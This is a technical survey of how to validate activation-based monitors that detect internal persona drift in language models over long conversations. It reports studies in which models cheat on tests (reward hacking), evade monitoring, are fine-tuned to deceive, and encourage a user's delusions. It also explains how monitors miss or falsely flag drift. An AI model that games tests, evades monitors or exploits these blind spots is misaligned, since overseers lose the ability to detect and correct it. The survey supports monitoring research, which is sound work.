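# Ground truth for validating monitors of internal drift over long episodes

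## What a drift monitor reports and what would show it is right

A drift monitor is a program that reads a language model's internal computations during a long *episode*, meaning one continuous conversation or agent run from first turn to last. It computes a score from them at each turn and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The alarm is meant to signal *internal drift*, a change during the episode that moves the model's internal state away from its normal condition in a way that matters for its behaviour.

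People want drift monitors because some failures build up over many turns. Developers train chat models to act as a helpful assistant, but the models tend to move away from that personality as an interaction goes on. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) calls this tendency persona drift and cites earlier work that found significant drift within eight rounds when Meta's LLaMA-2-70B chatted with itself. An operator who could see the change inside the model might step in before a user receives a harmful reply. But the operator first has to know that the monitor's alarms are right. That requires *ground truth*, meaning labels that show whether and when drift occurred and that can be trusted independently of the monitor.

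### From activations to an alarm

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each one through a stack of layers. The *activation* is the vector, often several thousand numbers long, that the model computes at one layer for one token. Many traits of a model's behaviour correspond, at least roughly, to directions in the space of these vectors. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) found directions for six traits, including empathy and sycophancy, in the small open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. To find each direction, the researchers had the model answer questions when told to show the trait and again when told to show its opposite, averaged the activations in each group, and subtracted one average from the other.

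A monitor can then use the *projection* as its score, which is the length of the activation along the chosen direction. For an activation a and a direction v:

projection = (a · v) / ‖v‖

In a simplified example with two numbers instead of several thousand, the direction (4, 3) has length 5, and the activation (2, 4) has a projection of (2×4 + 4×3)/5 = 4. If the activation later becomes (1, 2), the projection falls to 2. Designers differ in how they scale the projection and which tokens they use. Karny and colleagues divide by ‖v‖² to make traits easier to compare, and they read the last token of the user's message, before any reply exists. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) uses a direction that points towards a model's default assistant character, and averages over the tokens of a turn.

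Suppose a monitor's direction also points towards normal assistant behaviour, so that low scores are suspicious. The operator has run it on many ordinary episodes, seen the score dip below 2.5 at some turn in only 1% of them, and put the threshold there. A new conversation produces these scores:

| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 4.0 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

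The monitor raises an alarm at turn 9, after a drop in its score that seems to start around turn 5 and partly reverses at turn 8. So far, we know only that the score changed. The model may have lost its usual character, or the user may have brought up a death in the family at turn 5, lowering the score because the model's internal state is different in conversations about grief.

### Three claims behind one alarm

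The operator could take the alarm to mean that the model's present state is abnormal. Checking this requires a *state label*, an independent judgment of the model's condition at turn 9. Karny and colleagues built something close to one. They had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, write system prompts (standing instructions) that asked for each trait at levels from 1 to 10, and they treated the requested level as the truth. The scores tracked the requested levels with an R² of at least 0.90 for all six traits. Three people also rated a sample of the prompts, and their ratings differed from the intended level by about one point on average. This is decent evidence that the score tracks a state imposed by instruction. But the instruction set the level before the conversation began, so the test didn't show whether the score can detect a change during a conversation.

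The alarm can also be read as meaning that the state has changed since the start. Checking this requires an *onset label*, which records the turn at which drift begins or states that it never does. An abnormal state may not have changed at all. For example, a model instructed to play a cruel pirate is unusual from turn 1 and may stay exactly as unusual to the end. Something may also have changed when a score slides from 4.0 to 3.0, even though it never crosses the threshold in the example.

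*A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) defines the onset of drift in an agent run as the step from which the run can no longer follow any faithful way of doing the task. The paper adds that an agent may return to proper behaviour for a while after that step and then drift again. An onset label therefore can't be used to label the agent's state at every later turn.

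The strongest interpretation of a drift monitor's warning is that harmful behaviour will follow. Checking this requires an *outcome label*, a record of what the model went on to do, and the label depends heavily on how far ahead one looks. Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, had one AI agent press another for up to 20 rounds to reveal a secret. In one episode the target agent refused in rounds two to five and leaked the secret in round six. Raghav labelled each of the target's model calls in three ways: whether this call leaks, whether a leak comes in this round or the next, and whether the episode ever leaks. Every scored call in that episode was positive when the label was whether the episode ever leaks, but only one was positive when the label was whether that call leaks.

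Raghav then trained a *probe*, a simple classifier on activations, to rank the calls. On test episodes with the model Qwen3-32B, it ranked a leaking call above a non-leaking one 98% of the time when both came from the same scenario and round. It was only modestly accurate at predicting a leak in the current round or the next, and weak at predicting whether the episode would ever leak. A monitor can therefore score very well or poorly on the same episodes, depending on which outcome the evaluator chose.

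The labels in that experiment are about as reliable as labels can be, because a program can search the output for the exact secret, but they still label behaviour. An observable result used in place of a label of internal drift is a *behavioural proxy*, and it can mislead about what a monitor has detected. Raghav's probe also fired when the agent was about to share something it was allowed to share, so it responded more to the coming disclosure than to the broken rule. A classifier given only the text of the conversation reached 0.96 on the same test, so the activations could add little.

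### Why trusted labels are scarce

Bad episodes are rare in ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Severe potential to distort a user's view of reality, the most common of their severe categories, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000, so a random sample of 1,000 chats may contain one severe case or none. Coding agents misbehave more often. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports severe overselling of success in 1.8% of sessions in a public collection, and severe evasion of monitoring in 1.9%. Both papers counted behaviour, so their figures are not rates of internal drift, but they give the scale of the problem.

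Reading more chats would not be enough, because a model's behaviour does not reliably show its internal state. In Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), researchers tracked an activation pattern for "desperate" while Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted a programming task that it could not complete honestly. The pattern strengthened after each failure, spiked when the model considered cheating, and subsided once the cheat passed the tests. When the researchers artificially strengthened the pattern, the model cheated more often, in some cases while its text stayed composed and methodical. An annotator judging by tone would have marked the runs with composed text as normal. The pattern also became active when the model merely read someone else's desperate emails, so a high reading need not reflect the model's own state.

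The most thorough treatment of this labelling problem concerns deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that nobody can yet test a detector of strategic deception properly, because researchers lack examples that they can confidently call deceptive or honest. Calling a model deceptive means making a claim about its beliefs and goals, and the three researchers, all at Google DeepMind, describe several ways in which the claim can fail:

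- A model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice may have a reflex and no aim of misleading Alice.
- A model told to play a secret agent under questioning by the President may be writing fiction. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that prompt falsely, but with stage directions about its posture and its gaze.
- A prompt may change what the model takes to be true. Gemini, told that it was the rival model Qwen, kept to that identity so firmly under questioning that Smith and colleagues doubt it was lying.

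They also discuss the obvious workarounds: labeling known falsehoods instead of deception, trusting the model's written reasoning, fine-tuning a known belief into a model, studying naturally occurring cases, or hoping that success on easy cases extends to hard ones. They consider these worth pursuing but insufficient.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a later study from the UK AI Security Institute, surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had fine-tuned to deceive. It found limited evidence that most of these models held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. Cooney and colleagues note that verifying such a belief is itself a kind of lie detection, so the test set can only contain lies that some method already detects.

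Much of this also applies to drift. The circularity is almost the same, since a researcher who confirms internal drift with a second reading of the activations has used one drift monitor to validate another. Role-play is also a problem, because if a user asks for a villain's monologue and gets one, the activations will change, and somebody has to decide whether a requested character counts as drift. Changed beliefs are a third problem. A long conversation should change what a model represents, and labels have to distinguish that change from a departure from the model's normal condition.

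The demand for intent does not carry over to drift, because a model that slides into flattery has drifted whether or not it has any aim. Smith and colleagues set sycophancy aside as something that can readily be measured from behaviour. A monitor for ordinary long chats also doesn't have to assume that the model is trying to fool its testers, although the full argument applies again if the monitor is meant to catch a model that is. Because drift happens at a particular time, researchers can cause a change at, say, turn 40 and compare the turns before and after it within one episode.

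### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

Four quantities describe how well a monitor's alarms match the labels. *Recall* is the share of drifted episodes in which the monitor raises an alarm. *Precision* is the share of alarms that correspond to real drift. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of episodes without drift in which the monitor raises at least one alarm. *Delay* is the number of turns from onset to alarm. If drift in the example above starts at turn 5 according to a trusted label, the alarm at turn 9 has a delay of four turns. Without an onset label, an alarm at turn 2 of that episode would count as a success, although drift had not yet started.

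Statisticians have long studied the trade-off between delay and false alarms in change-point detection, and *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes the same framing for language models. A detector's delay means little without its recall. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) tested detectors that check each token for the start of a made-up claim, with the true onsets labeled by humans. The better detectors caught fewer than a third of the onsets. They reacted to those within 11 to 13 tokens, but the delay rose to between 56 and 66 tokens when Itkin counted the misses.

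Papers on monitors most often report *AUROC*, the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one (ties count half, and one flips the sign if low scores are suspicious). Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC involves no threshold, so it is of limited use to an operator who has to set one. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested a monitor meant to predict when an agent would obey malicious instructions planted in its data. Its AUROC was 0.92, but at a threshold set for 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 18.7% to 20.0%. Gao considers the test slightly too small because a standard fixed in advance required 40 such cases, but bad luck is unlikely to explain missing all 38.

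Rarity does further damage. Take 100,000 episodes with drift in 1 of every 1,000, a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. The monitor catches 90 of the 100 drifted episodes. It also raises an alarm in 999 of the 99,900 normal ones. Precision is 90/(90 + 999), or about 8%, so roughly eleven of every twelve alarms are false. In general, with drift in a share π of episodes, recall R and false-alarm rate F:

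precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) works through the same numbers for defences against deceptive interactions. Precision rises to 47.6% if attacks are ten times as common, or to 47.4% if the false-alarm rate falls to 0.1%. Because precision depends on the base rate, while AUROC does not, a test set that is half drifted and half normal will make the alarms look far more trustworthy than they would be in use.

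False alarms also accumulate over the turns of a long episode. If a monitor gives a false alarm on 0.1% of normal turns, the chance of at least one false alarm over 1,000 independent turns is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Keeping that chance to 1% would require a per-turn rate of about 0.001%. Turns in a real conversation are not independent, because a score that is odd at one turn is often still odd at the next. This usually lowers the per-episode rate, but by how much has to be measured. Gao points out that without an assumption about dependence, the per-episode rate can lie anywhere between the per-turn rate and that rate times the number of turns, which here means 0.1% to 100%. Raghav's probe, for example, flagged 5% of benign calls at its threshold, but halting the agent at any alarm would have stopped most benign episodes.

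The evaluator therefore needs a fair number of whole episodes with trusted labels. By Gao's formula, setting a threshold that keeps false alarms to 5% with 95% confidence takes at least 59 independent normal episodes, and a 1% limit takes 299. Drifted episodes are harder to get. If a monitor raises an alarm in nine of ten drifted episodes, its measured recall is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to nearly 100%.

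### Where researchers get their labels

Researchers have made, found or approximated labels for drift in seven ways.

- In simulated conversations, a second language model plays the user and takes the talk into subjects that researchers expect to cause drift, and an LLM judge (a language model that scores text against a written rubric) may rate the replies.
- In activation steering, researchers add a vector to the model's activations while it runs, so they know when and in which direction they changed its internal state.
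- For a model organism, researchers fine-tune a model to have a known behaviour and use it as a test case.
- With scheduled changes, they write a change into a long dialogue at a turn chosen in advance.
- With copied sessions, they duplicate a real session at several points and put test questions to the copies, which leaves the original undisturbed.
- In agent work, they take the failure of the task as a sign that the agent drifted along the way.
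- With real chat logs, human annotators read the conversations and mark what went wrong in them.

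## The Assistant Axis, tested on simulated conversations

Simulated conversations are an easy way to get long episodes in which drift seems likely. In January 2026, Lu and colleagues used them to study the Assistant Axis, a direction in a model's activations that runs between its default helpful character and the other characters it can play. They mainly wanted to understand how models represent that default character. But the axis gives a score at every turn, and Anthropic, where three of the five authors work, also presents it as a way to detect when a model begins to drift. A test of that claim should use conversations in which the onset of drift is known, but it isn't known in the simulated ones. Most of the evidence for the monitor comes from a separate two-turn experiment and a handful of case studies.

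### How the axis is computed

Lu and colleagues studied the open-weight models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to help draw up 275 roles, from *editor* and *consultant* to *ghost* and *leviathan*, and to write five system prompts for each. Each model then answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role. One question was how the model views people who take credit for others' work, because an abrasive character should answer it differently from a diplomatic one.

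GPT-4.1-mini, acting as LLM judge, marked whether each answer played the role fully, partly or not at all. The researchers averaged the activations at a middle layer over all tokens of the fully role-played answers, which gave one vector per role. They also collected 1,200 answers to the same questions from the model as itself, with no system prompt or a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself", and averaged those too. The Assistant Axis v is the difference between the two kinds of average:

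v = d − (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)/n

Here d is the mean activation of the default Assistant, and r₁ to rₙ are the vectors of the n roles that the model played fully. A turn's score is the mean activation over the tokens of the model's reply, projected onto v. The higher the score, the more the reply resembles the model's usual Assistant answers rather than the average of the other characters.

The Assistant and the roles answered the same questions, so the subject of the questions can't explain the difference between them. But any other feature of role-played answers can affect the axis, such as invented life stories, poetic diction, emotional warmth, or not mentioning being an AI. An ordinary reply may change in some of these ways for harmless reasons.

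Using principal component analysis, Lu and colleagues found that the main line of variation among the role vectors was close to the Assistant Axis (their cosine similarity was above 0.71 at the middle layer, where 1 means the same direction). The default Assistant lay almost at one end of this line. Adding the axis to a model's activations also changed how readily the model took on other characters, so the direction is not arbitrary. The axis came entirely from single answers to prompted questions, so long conversations were a new kind of data for it.

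### Scores in 3,600 simulated conversations

A frontier model, which the researchers call the auditor, played the user in each conversation. They ran everything with three auditors (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) so that the results would not depend on one auditor's habits. There were four kinds of conversation: coding help, writing help, therapy-like talk, and philosophical talk about AI. The researchers wrote five user personas for each kind, and Kimi K2 generated 20 topics per persona. One therapy persona is a graduate student who writes to the model late at night, when no therapist is available, and wants to know why mild criticism from an advisor is paralysing.

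There were 100 conversations of up to 15 turns for each combination of conversation type, target model and auditor, or 3,600 in all. The target model had no system prompt and no sign that its user was another model.

In coding and writing conversations, the average score fell slightly but stayed in the normal range. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, it ended much lower for all three models and with all three auditors. Llama drifted further in philosophical conversations than in therapy-like ones. Gemma also drifted in some writing conversations, probably because the simulated users asked for particular creative voices.

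These conversations are labeled only by topic. Nobody marked which of them contained drift, or at which turn it began. Lu and colleagues use "persona drift" to mean the fall in the score, so by definition, every case of drift in this experiment shows up in the score. A monitor's recall, precision, false-alarm rate and detection delay are undefined here without a separate judgment of what happened in each conversation.

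The published curves are also averages. For each turn number, the researchers averaged the activations of all conversations that lasted that long, provided there were at least ten. A smooth decline in such a curve could mean that most conversations drift slowly, that a few collapse at different turns, or that the calmer ones end early and drop out of the average. When the researchers repeated the analysis with the principal component in place of the axis, some therapy and philosophy conversations scored low from the start, so their state was unusual but did not change during the episode.

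### Do low scores go with harmful replies?

Lu and colleagues tested the link to behaviour separately. They combined the 275 roles with ten harmless questions to make 2,750 opening turns, each of which told the model to play a role and asked it an unrelated question. They recorded the score of the model's first reply. Then they continued each opening separately with each of 440 harmful questions, such as a request for ransomware strategies. The full design would produce 1.21 million second replies.

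The first-turn score had a moderate correlation with the share of harmful second replies, between 0.39 and 0.52, with harm more common at low scores. A straight line through the scores would therefore account for 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful-reply rates. Replies near the Assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones, while low scores were followed by harm for some roles and not for others. *Angel* and *demon* lay about equally far from the Assistant, so a threshold on this score would raise an alarm for both or for neither, even though the demon gave harmful replies more often. Within this experiment, a high score is fairly reassuring, but an operator can learn little from a low one about whether the new character is dangerous.

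The labels are decent. DeepSeek-V3 graded the replies on a rubric with nine categories, from a flat refusal to instructions that a person could easily follow, and it agreed with a human evaluator on 91.6% of 200 samples. With a sample that size, the true agreement is probably between about 87% and 95%. The samples came from the paper's experiments on *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards). DeepSeek-V3 read only the text, so its labels don't depend on the activations being tested.

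It is much less clear that the experiment tests drift, because it has only two turns and nothing has time to build up. The role prompt is still in the conversation when the harmful question arrives, and it may cause both the low score and the harmful reply. A program that checked the prompt for the words "you are a demon" could have predicted the harmful reply without looking inside the model, and Lu and colleagues don't report a comparison with such a program. The rubric also counts a reply as harmful if it contains usable instructions for something dangerous, whereas the worry in a therapy-like conversation is that the model will flatter the user or encourage dependence, and a reply that did serious damage in that way could still count as harmless.

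### Accumulated drift or the current topic?

Lu and colleagues tested how well the latest user message alone predicts the score of the model's next reply. They took about 15,000 user messages per target model from the simulated conversations, converted each into an *embedding* (a vector that represents the meaning of a text), and fitted a regression on the embeddings. The embeddings explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the score, but only 10% of the variance in its *change* from the previous reply.

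*The Assistant Axis* concludes that a model's position on the axis depends mostly on the most recent message and less on its previous position. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the model high on the axis. It moved lower after emotional disclosures, demands that it describe its own experience, and requests to write in a particular voice.

The figure of 10% may look like a sign that something other than the message drives the changes, but a score with no memory at all could produce it. Suppose that each score is the sum of a part set by the latest message and some unrelated noise. Let q be the share of the score's variance that comes from the message, and let ρ be the correlation between the message part at one turn and at the next. The latest message then explains this share of the variance in the change:

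q(1 − ρ)² / (2(1 − qρ))

With q = 0.65, in the middle of the reported range, and ρ = 0.55, the result is 0.10. A correlation of 0.55 between neighbouring messages would be unsurprising in a conversation that stays on one subject. The latest message explains little of the change for two reasons. The change also depends on the starting point, which was set by the previous message, and the regression leaves that message out. Subtracting one score from another also combines the noise in both.

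The high figure doesn't rule out accumulated drift either. By turn 12 the simulated user has been reacting to the model's replies for some time, so the user's latest message reflects much of the conversation's history, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. If a model drifted and its user became more intense in response, the latest message would predict the score very well. Separating the two explanations would require an experiment that sends the same message after different histories, or at turn 3 in some conversations and turn 13 in others.

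The paper's closest example is a conversation in which a jailbreak told Qwen to act as a broker of inside information. The score fell when the user asked about the character's background and rose when the user asked for ordinary explanations. After enough explanations, it returned to the Assistant's normal range. Qwen's behaviour partly changed with the score. When the user then asked how to obtain a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs, although it had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions.

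A monitor could be right about the model's present state even if no drift has accumulated, so it is too simple to call the score a topic detector. But an operator who wants warning of gradual drift would instead get an alarm that goes off when users raise certain subjects. Many of those users would be bereaved or anxious people whose conversations are going well. Comparing scores only within one topic would remove part of the problem.

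Gao gives a general reason to compare such monitors with a reader of the text. A model computes its activations from the text, so once the whole text is known, the activations add no information about what will happen. They can still be a quicker or more convenient way to get that information, but showing this requires beating a text-only method on new data. For the Assistant Axis, an embedding of a single message explains 53% to 77% of the variance in the score. The rest contains noise and whatever the model carries over from earlier turns. Lu and colleagues do not test whether this remainder, which would matter most for detecting accumulated drift, predicts harmful replies.

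### Case studies of longer conversations

The paper's most direct evidence about long conversations comes from case studies in which a human or a frontier model played a user likely to bring out worrying replies. In one, the user became increasingly convinced they had discovered a new kind of mind in Qwen. Qwen hedged at first, but when the user later mentioned that relatives were concerned, it answered that the user was not losing touch with reality. In another, Qwen promised exclusive companionship to a user who was withdrawing from other people. In a third, Llama replied cautiously to a distressed user at first, then claimed a special bond with them, and eventually endorsed their wish to leave the world behind. In all three, the score declined as the replies grew worse.

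These conversations contain the kind of harm that the two-turn experiment leaves out, and nobody told the model to play a villain. The researchers replayed each conversation with the same user messages while applying *activation capping*, which stops the projection from falling below a set floor. The capped models hedged about AI consciousness and suggested contact with other people. Since the user messages were identical, the topic cannot explain the difference, so activity along the axis seems to influence the behaviour. But the researchers had also used these case studies to confirm their choice of capping settings, so the case studies were not an entirely fresh test.

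The simulated conversations provide very little evidence about a monitor's error rates. The researchers searched for conversations that turn bad and do not say how many they tried. There is no matching set of emotional conversations in which the model behaved well, so one can't tell how often the score falls without any harm. The score is also computed from the tokens of the reply, so only a low score at a turn before the harmful reply would count as a warning. The gradual declines suggest that such a warning might be possible, but nobody set an alarm threshold in advance and measured how many turns of notice it gave.

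The floor used for capping would be a poor alarm threshold. Lu and colleagues set it at the 25th percentile of a large collection of scores that included role-play, which turned out to be close to the average score of ordinary Assistant replies. An alarm set there would go off on roughly half of those replies.

### Simulated users as a source of test episodes

Some of the uncertainty comes from the simulated users. Lu and colleagues told the auditor model that it was playing a human in order to evoke "interesting persona behavior" in another model. They asked it to write short, blunt messages and to move to a related topic when a conversation reached its natural end. A person checked that the transcripts read naturally. This is a reasonable way to test whether drift can happen, but it doesn't show how often drift happens with real users, many of whom would have stopped after a few turns.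 Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the conversations probably aren't fully realistic examples of human use, and they suggest repeating the study with people.

The simulated user can drift as well. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews evidence that models given a persona depart from it as a conversation grows, perhaps because the original instruction has less influence as later text accumulates. *ISE* (2026) describes a method for generating training conversations for computer-operating agents that includes a rule to stop the simulated user from behaving like an assistant. If an auditor playing a distressed student begins to sound like a counsellor, the target's score may change because the target is now answering a different sort of person.

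The two models also influence each other. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* found that models in 20-turn debates took on traits of their partners, and that some partners had far more influence than others. Using three auditors protects against the quirks of any one of them, but not against habits that all three share.

An evaluator can check whether a simulated user stays in character. *SPASM* (2026) asks the simulated client the same questions about its concerns, emotions and motivation at set turns, and measures how far the answers move from the initial ones. Using this method on the auditors would let an evaluator discard conversations in which the user lost its character.

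A fixed script avoids this difficulty because the user cannot drift, and the evaluator knows exactly when each escalation comes. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) used 30 scripted messages, one for each day, from a stressed and isolated user who moves from odd experiences to psychotic ideas. A clinical psychologist on the team checked the protocol, and 15 models received the same messages in the same order. However, the user's messages do not respond to the model's answers. The schedule also shows when the user changes, but the model may change later or not at all. Only one of the 15 models, DeepSeek-V3, has openly available weights, so outsiders could not compute projections for the rest.

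Real transcripts can replace the simulated user. *DelusionEval* (2026) builds 677 conversation histories from the chats of 18 people who reported delusional spirals, and tests how current models continue them. It scores behaviour but does not read activations. An evaluator could run an open-weight model on the same histories and record its position on the Assistant Axis, although a different model wrote the earlier replies.

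### Later work on the axis

Other researchers have reused the method more than they have tested the monitor. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar direction from 40 neutral prompts that could be addressed either to an assistant or to a character such as a talking dog. Any change to a model's activations will shift the score somewhat if it happens to point in a similar direction to the axis. As a control, the study estimates the shift that geometry alone would produce and looks for effects beyond it. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) adapts the method to detectors of deception and sycophancy.

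No published study appears to have applied the Assistant Axis to real users' conversations and compared its alarms with independent labels of drift. Lu and colleagues used 18,777 replies from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real chats, but only to measure how much of the variation in activations their persona directions cover. The directions covered 19% to 34% of it, and the rest probably reflects content and syntax.

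The closest test with live users is an experiment by Karny and colleagues, in which 246 people talked to a chatbot. Participants who saw the chatbot's trait scores change from turn to turn anticipated and judged its behaviour better than those who saw no scores or a fixed display. The scores came from separate trait directions, not the Assistant Axis, so the experiment doesn't measure the axis's error rate for detecting drift.

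The reassuring result for coding may not hold in long real sessions. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the 23 models it tested sounded less like their usual assistant selves after a real coding session of 1,242 turns, whereas the simulated coding conversations stopped at 15. It measured the models' answers, not their position on the axis.

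## Drift produced by activation steering

In activation steering, the researcher chooses the turn at which the internal change begins, so the test has the onset label that the simulated conversations lacked. Depending on the added vector, the model's replies become more compliant, gloomier or crueller. Unfortunately, it is much easier to build a steering test that the monitor cannot fail than one whose result would apply to real drift.

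### Choosing the onset and the size

Let a(t) be the activation at turn t, v a vector of length 1, and λ(t) the strength of the steering. The steered activation is

a′(t) = a(t) + λ(t)·v

To make a drifted episode, the researcher keeps the steering strength λ at zero until a chosen turn, then raises it. For example, λ might be zero through turn 19, 0.5σ at turn 20, and then rise by 0.5σ each turn to 3σ at turn 25, where σ is the standard deviation of the monitor's score over ordinary turns. Running the same conversation with λ at zero throughout gives a matching episode without added drift. With enough pairs, an evaluator can compute recall, false-alarm rate and detection delay.

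Steering a conversation turn by turn is technically routine. *Asking Forever* (2026) does it to make models prolong conversations, as an attacker might. It steers for at most nine turns, then lets the model answer the user's original question without steering. However, no published study appears to have tested a drift monitor on steered episodes with an onset chosen in advance.

The size of the change also needs a meaningful unit. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) scales its vectors so that one unit of strength equals the gap between the model's activations with and without the behaviour. A strength of 0.5 then moves the activation by half that gap, for any vector or layer.

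Steering at a known strength doesn't guarantee a known effect. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) found that steered models sometimes correct themselves partway through an answer and try again. Without steering, the models did this in none of 7,892 trials. A turn that the schedule marks as drifted may therefore contain a reply in which the model has partly recovered. Because the schedule records only the intervention, the evaluator still has to check its effect on the model.

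### The circularity problem

Suppose that the monitor projects activations onto v, and that the researcher steers with the same v at the same layer. Because v has length 1, v·v = 1, and the new score is

v·(a + λv) = v·a + λ

The score rises by exactly λ, whatever v represents. The monitor would detect the steering equally well if v were a direction for cruelty, a direction for a harmless topic such as cheese, or a list of random numbers.

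The AUROC follows directly if the ordinary scores have a normal distribution and steering moves the whole distribution up by λ. The difference between a random steered score and a random unsteered one then has mean λ and standard deviation σ√2. The steered score is higher with probability

AUROC = Φ(λ/(σ√2))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This gives 0.76 at λ = σ, 0.92 at 2σ and 0.98 at 3σ, so a researcher can obtain almost any AUROC by choosing λ.

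The measured delay is just as arbitrary. If 1% of ordinary turns exceed the alarm threshold, the chance of an alarm at a given turn is about 9% for a shift of σ, 37% for 2σ and 75% for 3σ. A steeper steering schedule reaches the larger shifts sooner, so it produces a shorter delay whatever the monitor's direction represents.

Such a test can still be useful for comparing alarm rules, but it hardly needs a language model. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds shifts directly to synthetic streams of scores at turn 31. One detector caught a shift of 0.3 by turn 33 in 45% of the streams and a shift of 0.5 in nearly all of them. Another caught none, because its design prevented any alarm before turn 40. That defect would matter to an operator, and the test revealed it without any assumption about what the scores measure.

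The same kind of leak can occur in tests that don't involve activations. In *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark of agent logs, a program inserts drift at a recorded step and fills in a field of the log from that step onwards. A detector could find the onset by reading that field, so the benchmark scores detectors a second time with the field set to zero. In a steering test, the vector λv corresponds to that field, and the evaluator needs some way to keep the monitor from simply reading it.

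### Keeping the added vector out of the score

One remedy is to steer with a vector from a different source than the monitor's direction. If the steering vector u also has length 1 and its cosine similarity with the monitor's direction is c, the immediate rise in the score is λc instead of λ. At λ = 3σ and c = 0.3, the formula still gives an AUROC of 0.74 from the overlap between the two vectors alone. The evaluator can calculate this figure beforehand and check whether the monitor's measured AUROC exceeds it. *Many Are My Names* used this kind of control for its version of the Assistant Axis. If c is zero, the score at the steered layer changes only when the steering changes the text.

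No drift study appears to have done this, but an experiment on whether models can notice steering comes close. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven open models to report when someone had added a vector to their activations and which concept it stood for. They trained on 500 concepts and tested on 121 others. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of the injections and named the concept in 71.2%, and none of the seven models reported an injection on clean inputs. Without this training, no model detected more than 8.1% of the injections.

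They then computed vectors by other methods and gave them all the same length. Among the methods they list, detection was between 64% and 96% when the new vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 or more with the kind used in training, and 9% or less when the similarity was below 0.3. The models had learned to recognise a family of similar directions rather than internal disturbances in general. A monitor trained on steered episodes could do the same, and its recall on more steered episodes would then mainly measure how similar the vectors are. Low recall on a new vector counts against the monitor only if the vector changed the model's behaviour in the relevant way.

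Another remedy is to steer at one layer and read at a later one, so that the layers in between can use, change or discard what the researcher added. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering at a single layer didn't change the model's behaviour, because the effect disappeared a few layers later, as probes at successive layers showed. A monitor at the steered layer would have flagged a change that the rest of the model removed. When the researchers steered a range of layers, the effect lasted to the output.

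Reading at a later layer is only a partial remedy, because each layer adds its output to a running total and the injected vector carries forward unless later layers cancel it. The evaluator should also measure how much the vector overlaps with the direction the monitor uses at the layer it reads. Fonseca Rivera and Africa followed their injections through Gemma 2 9B from layer 28 to layer 41. Injections of different concepts gradually turned towards one shared direction, and the average cosine similarity rose from about 0.2 to 0.75. A fitted linear map predicted the final change much better than rescaling the original vector did, so the layers had transformed the injection as they passed it along. Neither study ran a drift monitor over an episode.

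The cleanest way to separate the steering vector's direct effect on the monitor from its effect through the text is to save the text the steered model wrote and run it through the same model without steering. The monitor then reads activations that the text alone produced. Monitors at or before the steered layer don't need this second pass. Steering at layer 20, for example, affects layer 10 only through the words the model goes on to write, so a monitor at layer 10 already reads what it would read in the unsteered model given the same text. At layer 20, subtracting the known steering term λv gives the same result. Later layers are harder to correct because they have already processed the change. *You Only Pass Once* (2026) trains a map that reconstructs the unsteered activation from the steered one, which is one possible way to handle them.

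In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) passed steered replies through the unsteered model as a baseline, but they measured only how far the activations differed. Nobody appears to have used re-reading to test a drift monitor. Re-reading is also seriously limited, because it tests whether the monitor recognises the text of a drifted model, which a text-only classifier might do as well. If steering makes a model desperate while its replies stay composed, the re-read text contains little sign of the desperation. A monitor that misses it there might still have detected it in the original run.

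### Directions for reading and for steering

The best direction for detecting a trait is usually not the best one for producing it, so an evaluator may not be able to validate a monitor's direction by steering along it and checking the model's behaviour.

Suppose that the average activations of kind and cruel replies differ by 1 on each of two coordinates, and that the noise is normal and independent, with a variance of 1 on the first coordinate and 9 on the second. A linear detector that uses the difference between the averages, (1, 1), has an AUROC of 0.67. Giving the noisier coordinate less weight, with (1, 1/9), raises the AUROC to 0.77. Steering from the average kind activation to the average cruel one still requires moving both coordinates by 1. In general, if Δμ is the difference between the averages and Σ is the covariance within each group, steering usually uses Δμ, while the best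 linear detector for normal noise is Σ⁻¹Δμ.

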